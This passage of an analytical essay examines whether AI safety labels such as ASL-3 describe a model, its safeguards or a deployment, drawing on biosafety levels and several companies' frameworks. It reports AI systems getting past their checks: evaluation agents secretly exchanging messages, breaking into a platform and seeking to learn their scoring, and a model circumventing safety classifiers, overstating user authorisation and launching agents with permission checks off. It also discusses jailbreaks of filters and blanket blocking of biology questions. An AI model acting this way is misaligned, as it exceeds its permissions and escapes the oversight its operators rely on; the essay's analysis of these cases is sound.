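The best argument for distinguishing the safeguards from the model comes from microbiology. Laboratories use two scales, each running from 1 to 4. A risk group rates an organism by the danger it poses. A biosafety level describes a laboratory's practices, equipment, design and staff training. Virginia Tech's guide for its researchers, *Risk Groups Biosafety Levels*, states that the level "is not a designation, or synonym, for the organism(s) being used". According to guidance from the University of Illinois, risk groups correlate with biosafety levels but do not equate to them, and a risk assessment determines how closely the two correspond in a given case.

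In the foreword to its *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020), the World Health Organization (WHO) acknowledges that the classifications in earlier editions led to the "misconception" that an organism's risk group corresponds directly to a laboratory's biosafety level. The actual risk also depends on the procedure and on the competence of the people carrying it out. The manual gives the example of a sealed vial of blood containing Ebola virus, which poses no risk to laboratory staff until they come into contact with the blood.

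COVID-19 testing showed this on a very large scale. Rapid tests, laboratory tests for the virus's genetic material and the isolation of live virus all involve the same organism. But WHO (2021) pointed out when it released the manual that people carry them out under entirely different degrees of containment, and that some testing happens outside laboratories. Similarly, the core principle of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* is to assess risk based on the particular procedure.

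AI models can also move between levels of protection while their abilities stay the same. Before it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic put its new ASL-3 classifiers in front of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model for which it had already found ASL-2 sufficient, and offered rewards to outsiders who could get past them. In that test, ASL-3 described the classifiers, since the model itself had not changed. Anthropic also said that it might return Claude Opus 4 to ASL-2 if it found the stronger protections unnecessary. Customers it has vetted can get exemptions from some of the classifiers' blocking, so two people may use the same model with different protections.

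In 2023, Anthropic named one limit of the parallel. The highest biosafety levels apply to pathogens that already exist, so a laboratory's designers can study a virus before they decide how to contain it. The higher ASLs would apply to systems that nobody has built, and Anthropic compared its position to "building the airplane while flying it".

Biologists also have a separate public scale for how dangerous an organism is, so they have less need to use the laboratory scale for that. Anthropic has no equally simple scale for its models. Its numbered thresholds of 2025 came closest, but few people outside the field would have recognised "CBRN-3", and Anthropic dropped the numbers in 2026. People who want a short name for how dangerous a Claude model is can easily find "ASL-3", and this probably explains much of the confusion better than carelessness does.

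WHO's remedy was to stop organising its guidance around fixed levels. The fourth edition sets core requirements for all laboratories and adds heightened or maximum control measures where a risk assessment shows they are needed. Anthropic's 2026 change from lists of controls to arguments about risk is similar in spirit. Both changes let people fit the protection to the case but make an outsider's job harder. An inspector can quickly check a list of equipment, but needs expertise and access to the evidence to judge whether somebody has reasoned well about a risk.

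### The promise to define the next level

The new meaning of ASL also helped Anthropic respond to criticism over an earlier commitment. In 2023 the company had committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections as a precaution, its policy still did not describe the ASL-4 safeguards. On the day of the release, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. A spokesperson told the publication that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision, after which the levels stood for increasingly strict safety measures.

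How much of its promise Anthropic left unfulfilled depends on the version. The general version, in a passage about future levels and their safety measures, was to "define ASL-4". A more specific version promised only the ASL-4 evaluations, due when training continued past the ASL-3 warning signs. The table in the same document included capabilities and "warning sign evaluations", which are tests meant to show that a model is nearing a level.

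By May 2025 Anthropic had published the capabilities as the CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 thresholds, and it contacted Obsolete after its article came out to point this out. Obsolete added the response to the article and replied that the detailed warning-sign evaluations were still missing, which seems right. The contents of the ASL-4 standards were also missing, and Anthropic planned to describe them in a future update.

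Anthropic had disclosed the change, but not prominently. In the changelog entry for version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, Anthropic says it has dropped its commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It commits instead to reconsidering the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. The summary of that version on Anthropic's website describes the updates as minor and mentions the new commitment, but not the one it replaced. Obsolete's corrected article notes that a document linked from the website, with the changes marked, did discuss the dropped commitment.

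Anthropic's reason has some force. When ASL-3 was a class of models, the first model in that class clearly triggered the promise to define the next class up. Once the levels became sets of safeguards, a company could have ASL-3 security and ASL-2 deployment protections for the same model, so it was no longer clear which level it had to define next, or when.

The redefinition made the old promise awkward to state, but Anthropic could still have restated it in the new terms and kept it. It could have promised to publish the tests and safeguards for the next threshold in an area before applying the safeguards for the current one. By March 2025 it had two numbered thresholds in each of its two areas, which was enough to make that promise.

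Version 2.2 still committed Anthropic to describing the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before it trained or deployed a model that reached that threshold. Outsiders might therefore learn about the safeguards only just before Anthropic needed them, which would leave little time for criticism, whereas under the 2023 promise they would have learned about the next level's tests a whole level ahead.

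Anthropic's defenders answer that the policy was never meant to be fixed. The spokesperson told Obsolete that the company could not alter its commitments whenever it liked, because the board has to approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to hold itself accountable. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the 2026 rewrite, says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The post also concedes that it had been easy to get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast". GovAI judged the rewrite by a similar standard, saying it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but it feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

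These replies defend the right to change a promise, but they don't address Obsolete's complaint about how quietly this one was dropped. The episode is a reason to check old commitments against new definitions, but it isn't much of a reason to reject the safeguards reading. Anthropic had already named safeguards as the primary meaning of ASL in its September 2023 footnote, long before it had a model that might need ASL-3.

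### Whether the safeguards work

A company can require a standard without meeting it, and Version 2.2 allowed for this. If Anthropic could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, its leaders could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or using a weaker model for some subjects. If the interim measures failed, Anthropic committed to withdrawing the model or, where the problem was security, deleting the weights.

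Biosafety levels have the same gap, because workers can still be infected in a laboratory that has the right airlocks for its level. A review cited by WHO found that human factors, not failures of engineered controls, caused most of the recent laboratory infections. The factors behind known and possible exposures included missing protective equipment, ignored risk assessments and poorly trained staff.

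In May 2025 Anthropic reported on the protections it had built for Claude Opus 4. The main addition was a set of classifiers, which are language models that block a narrow range of dangerous content as it appears. Slower monitoring systems look for what the classifiers miss, and outside firms watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. To protect the model's weights, Anthropic limited how much data can leave its systems and required a second person to authorise sensitive actions.

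Anthropic assessed its own measures and concluded that they met the deployment standard, but it acknowledged several limitations. It expected the first implementation to be imperfect. Its bug bounty programme and other tests had uncovered a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which it said it had found remedies. The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, although the CBRN-3 threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The measures were also not intended to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, although they often did.

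Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, is more cautious. It describes the ASL-3 protections largely by their components and promises classifiers at least as robust as the company's first ones. Anthropic expects these protections to keep individuals and small teams from becoming significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but it offers no guarantee against attackers who continually adapt. On this reading, an outsider can learn from the "ASL-3" label which kinds of protection are present and that they should be no weaker than before, but not how well they work, which the policy states only as an expectation.

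Outside tests suggest that safeguards have improved a great deal but that people can still get through them. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 presents results from two years of British government testing. The institute's experts looked for universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, this was roughly a 40-fold improvement, but every system tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass.

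A fortyfold increase in the time needed to break a model's safeguards can still leave that time short. If an expert had needed ten minutes to break the older model's safeguards, the newer model's would have taken less than seven hours, or about one working day. That is a serious obstacle for a casual user but a much smaller one for a patient group with the right skills.

For weapons, however, the time to the first breach may matter less than how long a jailbreak keeps working. The biosecurity experts whom Anthropic consulted thought that a model would mostly contribute through repeated help over a long period, so brief access would be of little use to an attacker. Anthropic aims to reinforce its classifiers within days or weeks of discovering a jailbreak. It also found that some jailbreaks make the model markedly less capable. The safeguards could therefore succeed even if experts can always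 find a jailbreak, provided that the company notices quickly. Anthropic is still uncertain how long an attacker would need access, which largely determines whether a repair time of weeks is good enough.

Protection also varies substantially between developers and between categories of misuse, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary of the institute's findings. A model's safeguards may work well against questions about viruses but poorly against questions on another subject, as one would expect if a company builds its best filters for one danger first. A single label for all the safeguards would hide this difference.

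More recent results show that the gap between companies can be wide. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four leading models by the cost of reliably jailbreaking them to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts, while Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than 300 dollars.

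A jailbreak that takes few resources does not by itself put a company in breach of its own framework, because the framework may require strong filters only above a capability threshold that the model has not reached. Google, for instance, had found Gemini 3.1 Pro to be below its critical capability level (CCL) for cybersecurity. An attacker who fails against Claude can turn to a competitor's model, so the protection that Anthropic's safeguards give the public depends partly on the capabilities of less protected models.

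## The case that a label should describe the deployment

The case for labelling deployments is that a model's risk depends on the particular release, with its own users, tools and safeguards. A volunteer in a test with the refusals switched off, a customer of a public chatbot and an engineer inside the company may all be using the same weights, but their chances of causing a catastrophe differ greatly. A label can therefore describe how much risk a release adds only if it covers the model, its filters and the people who try to get past them. Regulators similarly license a drug for particular patients at particular doses.

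None of the three companies' main labels describes a deployment. Google's procedure for deciding whether a risk is acceptable comes closest, because it ends in a judgement about a proposed release.

### Google's risk acceptance procedure

Under the procedure in version 3.1 of its framework, Google tests a new frontier model against each CCL and each tracked capability level before first releasing it outside the company. If the model has reached none of them, Google accepts the risk and the procedure ends.

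If the model has reached a level for misuse, such as help with cyberattacks, Google requires the product's safeguards to have made the remaining risk of harm acceptable. It also requires the weights to have the security it recommends for that level, unless it judges that less security is adequate (for instance, because comparable models have no more) or that the benefits of publishing the weights exceed the risks.

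Google applies the condition on product safeguards only to external deployment, because it considers its ordinary controls on employees, such as background checks and access limits, enough to deal with misuse by insiders.

Models that have reached a CCL for AI research need acceptable safeguards before high-risk internal use as well, since a model with goals of its own could do harm even if no customer used it. The same requirement applies to models at the tracked level for stealth, but Google may also accept the risk if it judges a model very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make its stealth dangerous.

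A governance body reviews the assessment before launch. Google may revise its argument in response to monitoring after launch, and any material change to a safety case goes back for review. Google repeats the full capability assessment for a later version only if the model has become materially more capable and the improvement could undermine the original reasons for accepting the risk.

A release that Google has approved may involve a model too weak to contribute much to a catastrophe, or a dangerous model with safeguards that Google considers good enough. The invented model Heron would have passed in July because of its rebuilt filters, while a model that was useless to a weapon-maker would have passed without filters. Outsiders could not tell these cases apart from the approval alone.

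A footnote to the framework lets Google skip the capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if the governance body finds that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. This judgement depends almost entirely on the deployment, because with so few users, all of them known, Google can argue that the risk is small whatever the model can do.

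### Added risk and other companies' models

Google considers its deployment safeguards adequate when they have reduced "the increase in likelihood of harm" from the proposed release to an acceptable level. An increase is the difference between two probabilities:

added risk = P(harm if Google releases the model) − P(harm if it does not)

The second term explains why a rival's weak safeguards can count in favour of a release. In an invented example, the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack is 1 in 1,000 when no capable model is available, and either of two poorly protected models alone would raise it to 5 in 1,000. Because an attacker needs only one of them, the two together raise it to 5.5 in 1,000. The company that releases first adds 4 in 1,000. Its rival, releasing a month later, adds 0.5 in 1,000 and may call that acceptable.

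This reasoning is sound for a single release, because withholding a model protects few people if they face the same danger from another one. But if the first company then repairs its filters, its rival's model adds a risk of about 4 in 1,000, eight times the figure the rival based its decision on, even though the rival has changed nothing. Two companies could also each use the other's product to excuse their own weak filters. In the framework, Google lists the comparison with other models as one of several considerations and does not specify how much weight it gets.

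### Who makes the decision

OpenAI says that its leadership decides on releases, and Anthropic says that its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer do. Google's framework refers only to "the appropriate governance function". It describes responsibilities within the company as clearly defined but doesn't give the definitions, so an outsider can't tell who accepted a given risk.

Approval doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of risk at any of the three companies. Anthropic's decision-makers weigh benefits as well as risks, and Google wants its safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". A company can reasonably accept more risk from a model that many hospitals want than from one with little demand. Both models would then be "approved" despite posing different levels of risk.

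### One model under two names

Anthropic offers the clearest example of a single model in several deployments. Its launch announcement of 9 November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes the two as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations that want Mythos must apply through one of two verification programmes, one for security work and the other for the life sciences. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on their system card, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the only difference is Mythos's more permissive safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September describes the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as two configurations with identical weights.

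Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards and access, so a capability finding about one holds for the other. In September Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. That judgment applies both to the Fable a student uses for programming and to the Mythos used in a vetted laboratory. Some other findings carry over too. When Anthropic launched the first Fable and Mythos models in June, it ran its alignment tests on Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the underlying model was the same.

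Users can get different things from the model depending on whether they use it as Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, safeguards on most Claude applications pass flagged questions about cybersecurity to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and flagged questions about biology to Claude Opus 5. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent with its safeguards on and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent, so the safeguards lowered the public version's score very little. For cybersecurity and protein design, the page gives only Mythos's results. The column headed "Fable 5.2" contains a cybersecurity score of 76.3 per cent, which a small note in the cell attributes to Mythos 5.2. A hurried reader could mistake that score for a measure of what the public can do with Fable.

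Even "general access" covers more than one arrangement. By default, Anthropic keeps Fable users' messages for 30 days to look for misuse. Some business customers have an agreement under which it keeps nothing. Eligible ones can keep using Fable 5.2 on those terms until Anthropic finishes a system that monitors data on the customer's own computers. Developers who use the model through Anthropic's API have to set up the switch to a weaker model themselves.

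Mythos is also available by more than one route. Besides the vetted users, every company with a Claude Enterprise subscription can use Claude Security, a product that runs on Mythos 5.1, scans the company's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. Claude Security has far more potential users than the verification programmes, but they can do much less with the model because the product limits them to one defensive task.

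The table compares these conditions with two others, use by Anthropic's own staff and a hypothetical release of the weights.

| Condition | Who can use the model | What stands between the user and its full abilities |
|---|---|---|
| General access (Fable) | Anyone with a suitable account | Filters for cybersecurity and biology, with weaker models answering flagged questions |
| Vetted access (Mythos) | People and organisations that Anthropic has checked | Looser filters in the field for which they applied |
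| Claude Security | Any Enterprise customer | A product that only finds and repairs flaws in code |
| Internal use | Anthropic's staff | Monitoring, and restrictions on what the model can reach on the company's systems |
| Published weights (hypothetical) | Anyone with enough computing power | Nothing that a skilled user could not remove |

The model's ability to help make a known weapon is the same in every row, but the risk clearly differs. The last row would be the hardest to approve. Google's clause about the benefits of publishing weights replaces only the condition on security, so Google would still have to find the remaining risk acceptable. Because anyone could remove the safeguards, Google would have to base its case on the model's limited abilities or on what other public models already offer.

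A product name does not always identify which safeguards are in place. In the September system card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in one passage and "no safeguards" in another, which covers the version used to measure the model's underlying abilities. A vetted biologist and an Anthropic tester may therefore both be using "Mythos 5.1" under different restrictions. Anthropic partly makes up for this by stating in each section of the card which configuration it tested.

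### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic at first considered existing safeguards insufficient for a general release of a Mythos-class model, and let only a handful of organisations use one. Less than three months later it released Fable 5 to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 was more capable than anything Anthropic had released before, so the inherent risk had not fallen. Anthropic widened access because it had new safeguards.

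Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June. Three days later, the US government applied export controls to both after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

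On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July with a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts more harmless programming work. Mythos 5 came back first, even though it has fewer safeguards, because of who uses it. Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) that the organisations that got it back operate and defend critical infrastructure.

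In its account of the episode, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It says Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities". Both have the same weights, so the claim about Fable must be about its deployment, meaning what a user can get through the filters. That claim is useful, but it stays true only while the filters work.

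### Harm without a public release

A model can put outsiders at risk even when no customer is using it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that supposedly isolated agents had worked out how to exchange messages, and that their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. California has since sued OpenAI over the incident. A label for public releases would not have covered the break-in, because it happened during a test, with no customer instructing the agents.

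A deployment label might not have covered this harm either, depending on what a company counts as deployment. Google requires safeguards for high-risk internal deployment of its most capable research models but not for "further development", and testing arguably belongs to development. To cover this kind of harm, a deployment label would have to apply to every setting in which the model can act, including the company's own experiments.

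Ordinary internal work produces smaller incidents. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases the model started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Together these cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of the monitored responses, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal. Heavy use can still produce many cases at a low rate. At 0.01 per cent, a million responses would include a hundred.

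Some models are never released to the public but are used inside the company that made them. In August, Anthropic's researchers were making heavy daily use of Model 2. The company told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions it trains and tests with no intention of releasing them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Model 2 is also better at AI research than the company's public models. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5.

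### What Anthropic's Risk Reports assess

Anthropic's Risk Reports deal with internal and external use together. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers Model 2 and Mythos 5 and has a section on how the company reviews a model before using it internally. The report assesses the four dangers for which Anthropic's policy sets thresholds, including sabotage by misaligned models and help with weapons.

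Anthropic bases its conclusion about misalignment on several claims. It says that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from the misalignment it knows about is low, and that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that no one has noticed. If any of these problems did arise, Anthropic thinks its monitoring and other defences would have some chance of preventing a catastrophe, and a higher chance for some kinds of misalignment than for others.

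Anyone ranking a model's deployments from safest to most dangerous would need a separate ranking for each kind of harm. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from known misalignment, or from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, less likely in external use than inside the company. The reverse is probably true of harm from weapons, since the public includes more people who might want them.

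In August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The September system card attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic did not claim that the model had crossed a new capability threshold.

These ratings are the closest thing Anthropic has to a label for residual risk. But they cover a group of models and all their uses at once, so nobody can use them to work out the risk of giving Mythos to one more laboratory.

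### How quickly such statements go out of date

The main weakness of a statement about a deployment is that so many things can make it false. Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publishing it, noting that the earlier text had described the initial version of one set of safeguards. The withdrawal followed a day later and the new classifier within the month. Anthropic has since changed Fable 5's biology filters to block fewer harmless questions and allowed Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code at every level of access. By 9 November it had released three versions of the pair in five months.

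Risk Reports can't keep up with this. The report published on 14 August covered events only to 15 July, a delay that Mowshowitz thinks would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. Fable 5.1 came out less than three weeks after the report. Anthropic uses each new system card to explain how the new model affects the latest report's conclusions, which helps, but readers have to combine two documents to learn the current position.

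A statement can also be wrong from the start because nobody has noticed that a safeguard isn't working. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap in its classifiers that it had overlooked for eleven months. The estimate of the remaining risk had been too low because it relied on protection that was partly missing, although the findings about what the models could do were unaffected.

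### Private evidence and comparison

Outsiders can check some of the evidence for a deployment statement. Anyone with an account can attack a public product's filters, as FAR.AI did when it priced jailbreaks for four companies' models. Outsiders have a much harder time checking how well a company guards its weights, which customers it has vetted, or what its monitoring of internal use has found. Anthropic removed parts of the public version of its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview because they might help people misuse the model or might reveal commercially sensitive information. Both reasons are legitimate, but readers have to trust the report's conclusion without seeing all the evidence for it. Google says it will try to share information with governments when a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but says only that it may consider telling other outside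 organisations.

Capability findings also depend on private judgement. Mowshowitz agrees with most of Anthropic's decisions on the 5.2 model, yet he calls the company's threshold assessments "a function of vibes" and disputes its finding on automated research. But a deployment statement needs everything that goes into a capability finding, plus a judgement about safeguards, users and attackers, so there is more that the company can keep private and that critics can dispute.

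The June withdrawal shows how much two informed parties can disagree about the same deployment. The US government considered the Amazon jailbreak serious enough for export controls. Anthropic classed it as minor because the technique only unlocked routine defensive work and less capable models, including some from competitors, could find the same flaws. They had no agreed scale for settling the disagreement. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have since begun drafting one. Anthropic's proposal scores a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily people can find it. A shared scale would make one part of a deployment easier to compare, although a jailbreak's score on the first criterion could fall whenever somebody released a better public tool.

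A company would also have to choose which deployment to label. A separate statement for each row of the table above would be accurate, but few readers would keep track of them all, especially if the ratings also varied by type of harm. The company could instead publish one rating for the model's riskiest deployment. A cautious rating would have to allow for theft of the weights, so it would be close to the model's inherent risk, which capability findings already help to describe.

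## Does applying stronger safeguards show that a model is dangerous?

A company can put its strongest safeguards on a model without having found that the model is dangerous. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each did this through precautionary designations between May and August 2025, and each wrote at the time that it did not know whether its model had reached the relevant threshold.

Readers who take "ASL-3" or "High" to describe the model will conclude from such a launch that the model can help people make weapons. If they take the label to describe the safeguards, they will conclude only that certain protections are running, and will have to find out separately why the company turned them on.

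### Three designations from 2025

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it said it had "not yet determined" whether the model's capabilities required them. It had run many weapons-related tests, including expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous help), virology tasks, and trials of how much the model would help someone acquire a biological weapon. After these tests, Anthropic still could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help that calls for ASL-3.

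Anthropic's policy covered that case by requiring the higher standard both for a model that had reached a threshold and for one that the company had not yet determined was far enough below it. Anthropic also had a practical reason to start early, because it could test and refine the protections before it needed them. The tests did establish that Opus 4 needed nothing stronger than ASL-3.

Anthropic could still remove these protections, but in February 2026 it was improving them and still reported "substantial uncertainty" about whether its models had definitively passed its thresholds. It rewrote the thresholds that month, which left the original question about Opus 4 open.

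Google DeepMind went through a similar process with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that works on several lines of reasoning in parallel. According to the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the company ran its full set of evaluations because the model differed so much from earlier ones. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through attack scenarios, considering what a poorly resourced attacker would need at each stage. They estimated how much likelier the model made a successful attack and how much time it saved. In some parts of the process, they found that the model helped substantially more than searching the web. But interim results from independent testers showed inconsistencies and errors in the model's answers that only an expert would notice, which would seriously hinder an amateur.

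Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The company wrote that it needed "more detailed study" to determine whether the model had also reached the CCL itself. After an internal council reviewed a safety case, Google launched the model on 1 August with extra filters, monitoring and a procedure for closing abusive accounts. The security of the weights already matched what the CCL would have required.

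By November, Google had reported that further analysis "confirmed that the CCL was not met". It had also rewritten the threshold since August. The August version concerned a substantial increase in a poorly resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties, while the November version concerned additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google attributes its conclusion to the analysis, not the new wording, but an outsider can't easily separate their effects. Under the new wording, Google's next model, Gemini 3 Pro, did not even reach the alert threshold for these weapons, but Google still kept safeguards on it.

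OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (7 August 2025) announced that the company would treat gpt-5-thinking as High in biology and chemistry, as it had already done with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was how it summarised its threshold for High. It launched the model without settling whether the model met that threshold.

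The High designation applies to gpt-5-thinking, the slower model for harder problems. The GPT-5 product also includes a faster model, gpt-5-main, and a router that picks one of them for each conversation. Saying "GPT-5 is High in biology" is therefore imprecise, even apart from the doubt about the evidence.

### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds in 2026

Anthropic now calls its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1, for help with known weapons, and CB-2, for help with new ones. Its statements about CB-1 vary in strength, sometimes within one document. In the summary of the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". Later in the card, it writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold. It adds that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as passing it, and that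 Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than those models. After presenting some of the test results, it concludes that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold.

The summary suggests a capability finding, but the longer passages describe a precautionary designation. TheCB-1 label is more safely interpreted as precautionary, because those passages give the reasons for it. Anthropic's statement that "we treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities", about the Claude model released later that month, also fits this interpretation. Anthropic had used nearly the same words about Claude Opus 5 in July.

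Anthropic says its models do not reach the higher threshold, CB-2, but it applies extra safeguards anyway. It first did so in June with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic restricted dual-use research biology, which can serve medicine or weapons, and kept those restrictions for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. So a model can have safeguards against a danger without being designated as posing it, even as a precaution.

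The post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* takes this as evidence that companies now make many decisions in a grey area below their thresholds. It proposes warning levels between the existing ones, based on how far a model removes particular bottlenecks in making a weapon. These levels would at least give outsiders a name for Mythos 5's position.

In November, Anthropic again decided against CB-2, this time for Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz quotes the main evidence, an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to produce a research plan with the model's help. In the scenario on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in that time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no plan so far had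 scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the teams' plans would probably still fail.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants Anthropic to explain what kind of higher score would have changed it. He also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

The table shows the status of each designation, including that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the only case in which a company moved from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding.

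| Model | Threshold in doubt | The company's position at the time | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Weapons threshold for ASL-3 | Not yet determined | Left open; Anthropic has since replaced the threshold |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | CCL for CBRN weapons | More study needed | Withdrawn by November 2025 |
| GPT-5, thinking model (August 2025) | High in biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence | Open at launch |
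| GPT-6 Astra (August 2026) | Critical in cybersecurity | Could not rule it out | Confirmed by 1 September 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | CB-1 | "May cross" | Open at launch |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | CB-1 | Treated as having reached it | Open at launch |

### When it makes sense to act without knowing

These companies were consistent, because it can be right to install safeguards on a model that is probably harmless. The decision depends on the consequences of installing or omitting them, as well as on how likely the model is to be dangerous.

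Suppose that needless safeguards on a harmless model cost a company and its users 1 unit, in blocked questions and wasted work. Missing safeguards on a dangerous model cost 19 units. If the chance that the model is dangerous is *p*, then leaving the safeguards off costs 19*p* on average, and putting them on costs 1 − *p*, because they are needless only if the model is harmless. The company should act when

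19*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/20.

If the chance that the model is dangerous is 20 per cent, applying the safeguards is clearly the better choice, because the average loss is 0.8 units with them and 3.8 units without them.

If the company applies safeguards to 100 such models, each with a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, about 20 will need them. The total loss is about 80 units, compared with about 380 without safeguards. All 100 decisions are correct given what the company knows. But a newspaper that reported each decision as the discovery of a dangerous model would be wrong in about 80 cases.

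More generally, if a missed danger is *r* times as bad as a needless precaution, the company should apply safeguards when the probability of danger exceeds 1/(1 + *r*). If *r* is 99, that threshold is 1 in 100. The more heavily a company weighs a catastrophe, the less an outsider can infer about the model from its safeguards, because the company will apply them at a lower probability of danger. To infer danger from safeguards, an outsider would need to know *r*, which no company publishes.

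The cost of the safeguards matters just as much. A company that has already built its filters can add them to the next model at little extra cost. If the cost of needless safeguards in the example falls from 1 unit to a quarter of a unit, the company should apply them when the probability that the model needs them is above about 1 in 77. This is some reason to treat a launch under ASL-3 as weaker evidence of danger for the tenth model than for the first.

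Needless safeguards obstruct legitimate work, and Anthropic has been open about this. It deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It expected this to frustrate legitimate users but went ahead because misuse could be catastrophic. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August 2026, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. This changed the filter and not the model, so a reader who measured danger by the number of blocked questions would have wrongly concluded that Fable had become much safer.

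The example assumes that the safeguards work perfectly and that the losses from each kind of mistake are known. In practice, a company has to guess both the chance of a catastrophe and its size. More realistic assumptions would move the cut-off, but it would stay below one half as long as missing a danger is worse than taking a needless precaution.

### Why the doubt persists

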